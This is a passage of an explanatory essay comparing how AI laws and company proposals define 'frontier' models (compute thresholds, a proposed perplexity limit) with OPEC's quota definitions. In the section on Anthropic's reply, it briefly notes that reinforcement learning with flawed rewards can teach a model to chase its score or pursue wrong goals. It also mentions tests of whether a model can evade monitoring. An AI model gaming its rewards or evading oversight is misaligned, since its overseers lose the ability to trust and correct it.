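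Suppose answering users' questions takes another 300 × 10^24 operations in the first year. If a law counted them, the large model would become a frontier model because it was popular, without having learned anything. OPEC left out condensate for a similar reason, since a cap on it would also have restricted gas. But a model uses the same kind of computation to write synthetic data as to answer a customer. The EU guidelines count the computation for synthetic data and leave out the computation for customers, so whether it counts depends on its purpose.

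### "Frontier" as a company's own label

Before these laws, companies largely decided for themselves which of their models were frontier models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the separate safety report it usually published for major models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

OpenAI could defend the label because its reasoning models, such as o1, were better at hard problems. The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in 2023 also applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. But OpenAI had chosen the label and set the practice that depended on it, and outsiders had no definition to check the label against.

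OpenAI had used the label less consistently two months earlier. In the first version of its report on GPT-4.5, it wrote that the model was not a frontier model, although it was the company's largest language model at the time. OpenAI then removed the sentence. It did publish a safety report for GPT-4.5, so the label did the public little harm in that case.

A later dispute concerned a different definition. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. SB 53 requires large developers to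 follow their own frameworks, so ambiguous wording in a framework can now affect whether a developer has broken the law.

SB 53's compute threshold stops a company from choosing its own meaning of "frontier model", but a model can now be at the frontier in the ordinary sense and still fall outside the law's definition.

### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them took considerably less, and some had advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, attributes the announcement to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure included reinforcement learning.

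If the figure also includes everything else a regulator would count, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to stay below the line. McCandlish credits better training methods for much of the recent progress. Since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, though he can't be sure because other developers keep their figures secret. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on its smaller models, such as Haiku 5.5, and it disclosed the number that made the problem visible, which a company trying to exploit the definition would be unlikely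 to do.

The disclosure also showed how far off outsiders' estimates of training compute can be. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If they took less than 10^26, his guess was at least three times the true figure. By comparison, the IEA and OPEC's secondary sources differed by about 6 percent on the UAE's crude output in February 2026.

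Part of Nesov's difficulty was the unit, because an estimate based on the number of chips and the hours they ran depends on the precision of the numbers they process. Chips have usually performed about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and by Nesov's figures Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. An estimate that assumes the wrong precision could therefore be off by a factor of two to four. Converting Russian tonnes to barrels is a similar problem, but there the choice between two ordinary conversion factors changed the answer by less than 2 percent.

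backslashN thought the news was bad for proposed international agreements that would monitor large groups of chips to slow AI development. If a leading model takes less compute than people assumed, a smaller and harder-to-find group of chips can train one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that methods developed in 2026 make each operation worth about three times as much as before. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need about 10^26, and a threshold fixed before the improvement would no longer clearly include it.

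SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so an outdated definition stays in force until they pass a new one.

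### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would measure the trained model instead of the compute used to train it. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits.

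A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over the test text

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they measure it on the pretrained model.

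Pachocki bases his case on the abilities that OpenAI saw appear as the loss fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the figures. GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing problems in mathematics after OpenAI upgraded it. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a shared limit that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

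Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and relax them as safety methods improve. They also proposed that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate to pass each capability threshold. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the plan "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

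Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better methods as well as more arithmetic. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He thinks perplexity is a good measure to track but doubts that regulators could easily use it to compare developers. Companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

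Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 910 on the same passage. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the models' losses per token are 0.91 and 1.01. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters would remove the difference, but developers would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

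### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, so it doesn't change when developers make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

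Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3's capability score was 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. GPT-4.5 was well ahead of the other three by the pretraining measure, yet OpenAI at first described it as not a frontier model. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different things.

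Kaplan also expected developers to game a loss limit. He cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. A limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase its score or pursue the wrong goals if the rewards are flawed. He argued for combining several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

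OpenAI proposed using perplexity together with other evaluations, and Kaplan accepts it as one measure among several. The two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give it. Kaplan's table is strong evidence against relying on it alone, but the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. Pachocki's argument is partly about future models, because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. If most future gains come from pretraining, a limit on loss would capture more of them.

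### How far the comparison with oil holds

Venezuela's relabeling in the 1980s is most like OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1. Each used its own definition of a word that determined its obligations to others. But Venezuela had accepted a quota and earned money by selling condensate outside it, while OpenAI was under no legal limit and avoided writing a report. We can only guess whether OpenAI chose the label to avoid that work.

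The dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex resembles Nigeria's argument over Agbami, since each depended on one product and on facts that only the producer could fully check. In Europe, a developer whose model was trained with just over 10^25 operations could also make a similar argument, because it may contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission is in a better position than OPEC was, because it can demand information, evaluate the model itself, and classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 operations.

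Russia and Oman got the rule itself changed, and New York's amendment is the nearest AI case so far. Legislators dropped distilled models from the definition after negotiating with the governor. Like the 2019 OPEC+ decision, the amendment gave one set of parties a rule that others already followed. The public record doesn't show that developers asked for this particular change, or that any has since distilled a model because of it.

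The growth of reinforcement learning is the closest match to investment in exempt liquids. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and o3 while their pretraining loss hardly changed, much as Oman's total output held up while its counted crude fell. But no limit on loss existed then, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning because it worked, just as Gulf countries built most of their gas projects because they needed gas. Kaplan's warning that a limit would push developers further toward reinforcement learning is plausible but remains a prediction.

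Geology slows oil producers' response to an exemption. A country can't convert its crude wells into condensate wells. It needs a gas field, and Nigeria's Oso project took more than four years from the first agreement to production. AI developers can respond faster, because they can use many of the same chips for pretraining one month and for reinforcement learning or synthetic data the next. If a limit counted only one of these uses, the others could grow within months. The weak link between exempt status and growth in oil is therefore limited reassurance about AI.

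Counting everything toward the limit would also help less with AI than with oil. A barrel of condensate replaces at most about one barrel of crude, so a limit on total liquids would at least cap how much oil reaches the market. But better methods get more capability from each computing operation, so a limit on all of a developer's compute would weaken as training became more efficient. It would also restrict ordinary customers' use of the developer's models.

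Under current law, a frontier developer in California has to publish documents and report incidents, which costs little compared with training a leading model, so it gains little by staying below the threshold. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity is much closer to an oil quota, because it would stop a company from training or using a better model while a competitor might go ahead. OpenAI wrote that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. OPEC's members have the same worry about one another, but they can at least check exports by counting tankers, whereas the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December came from the companies' own tests.
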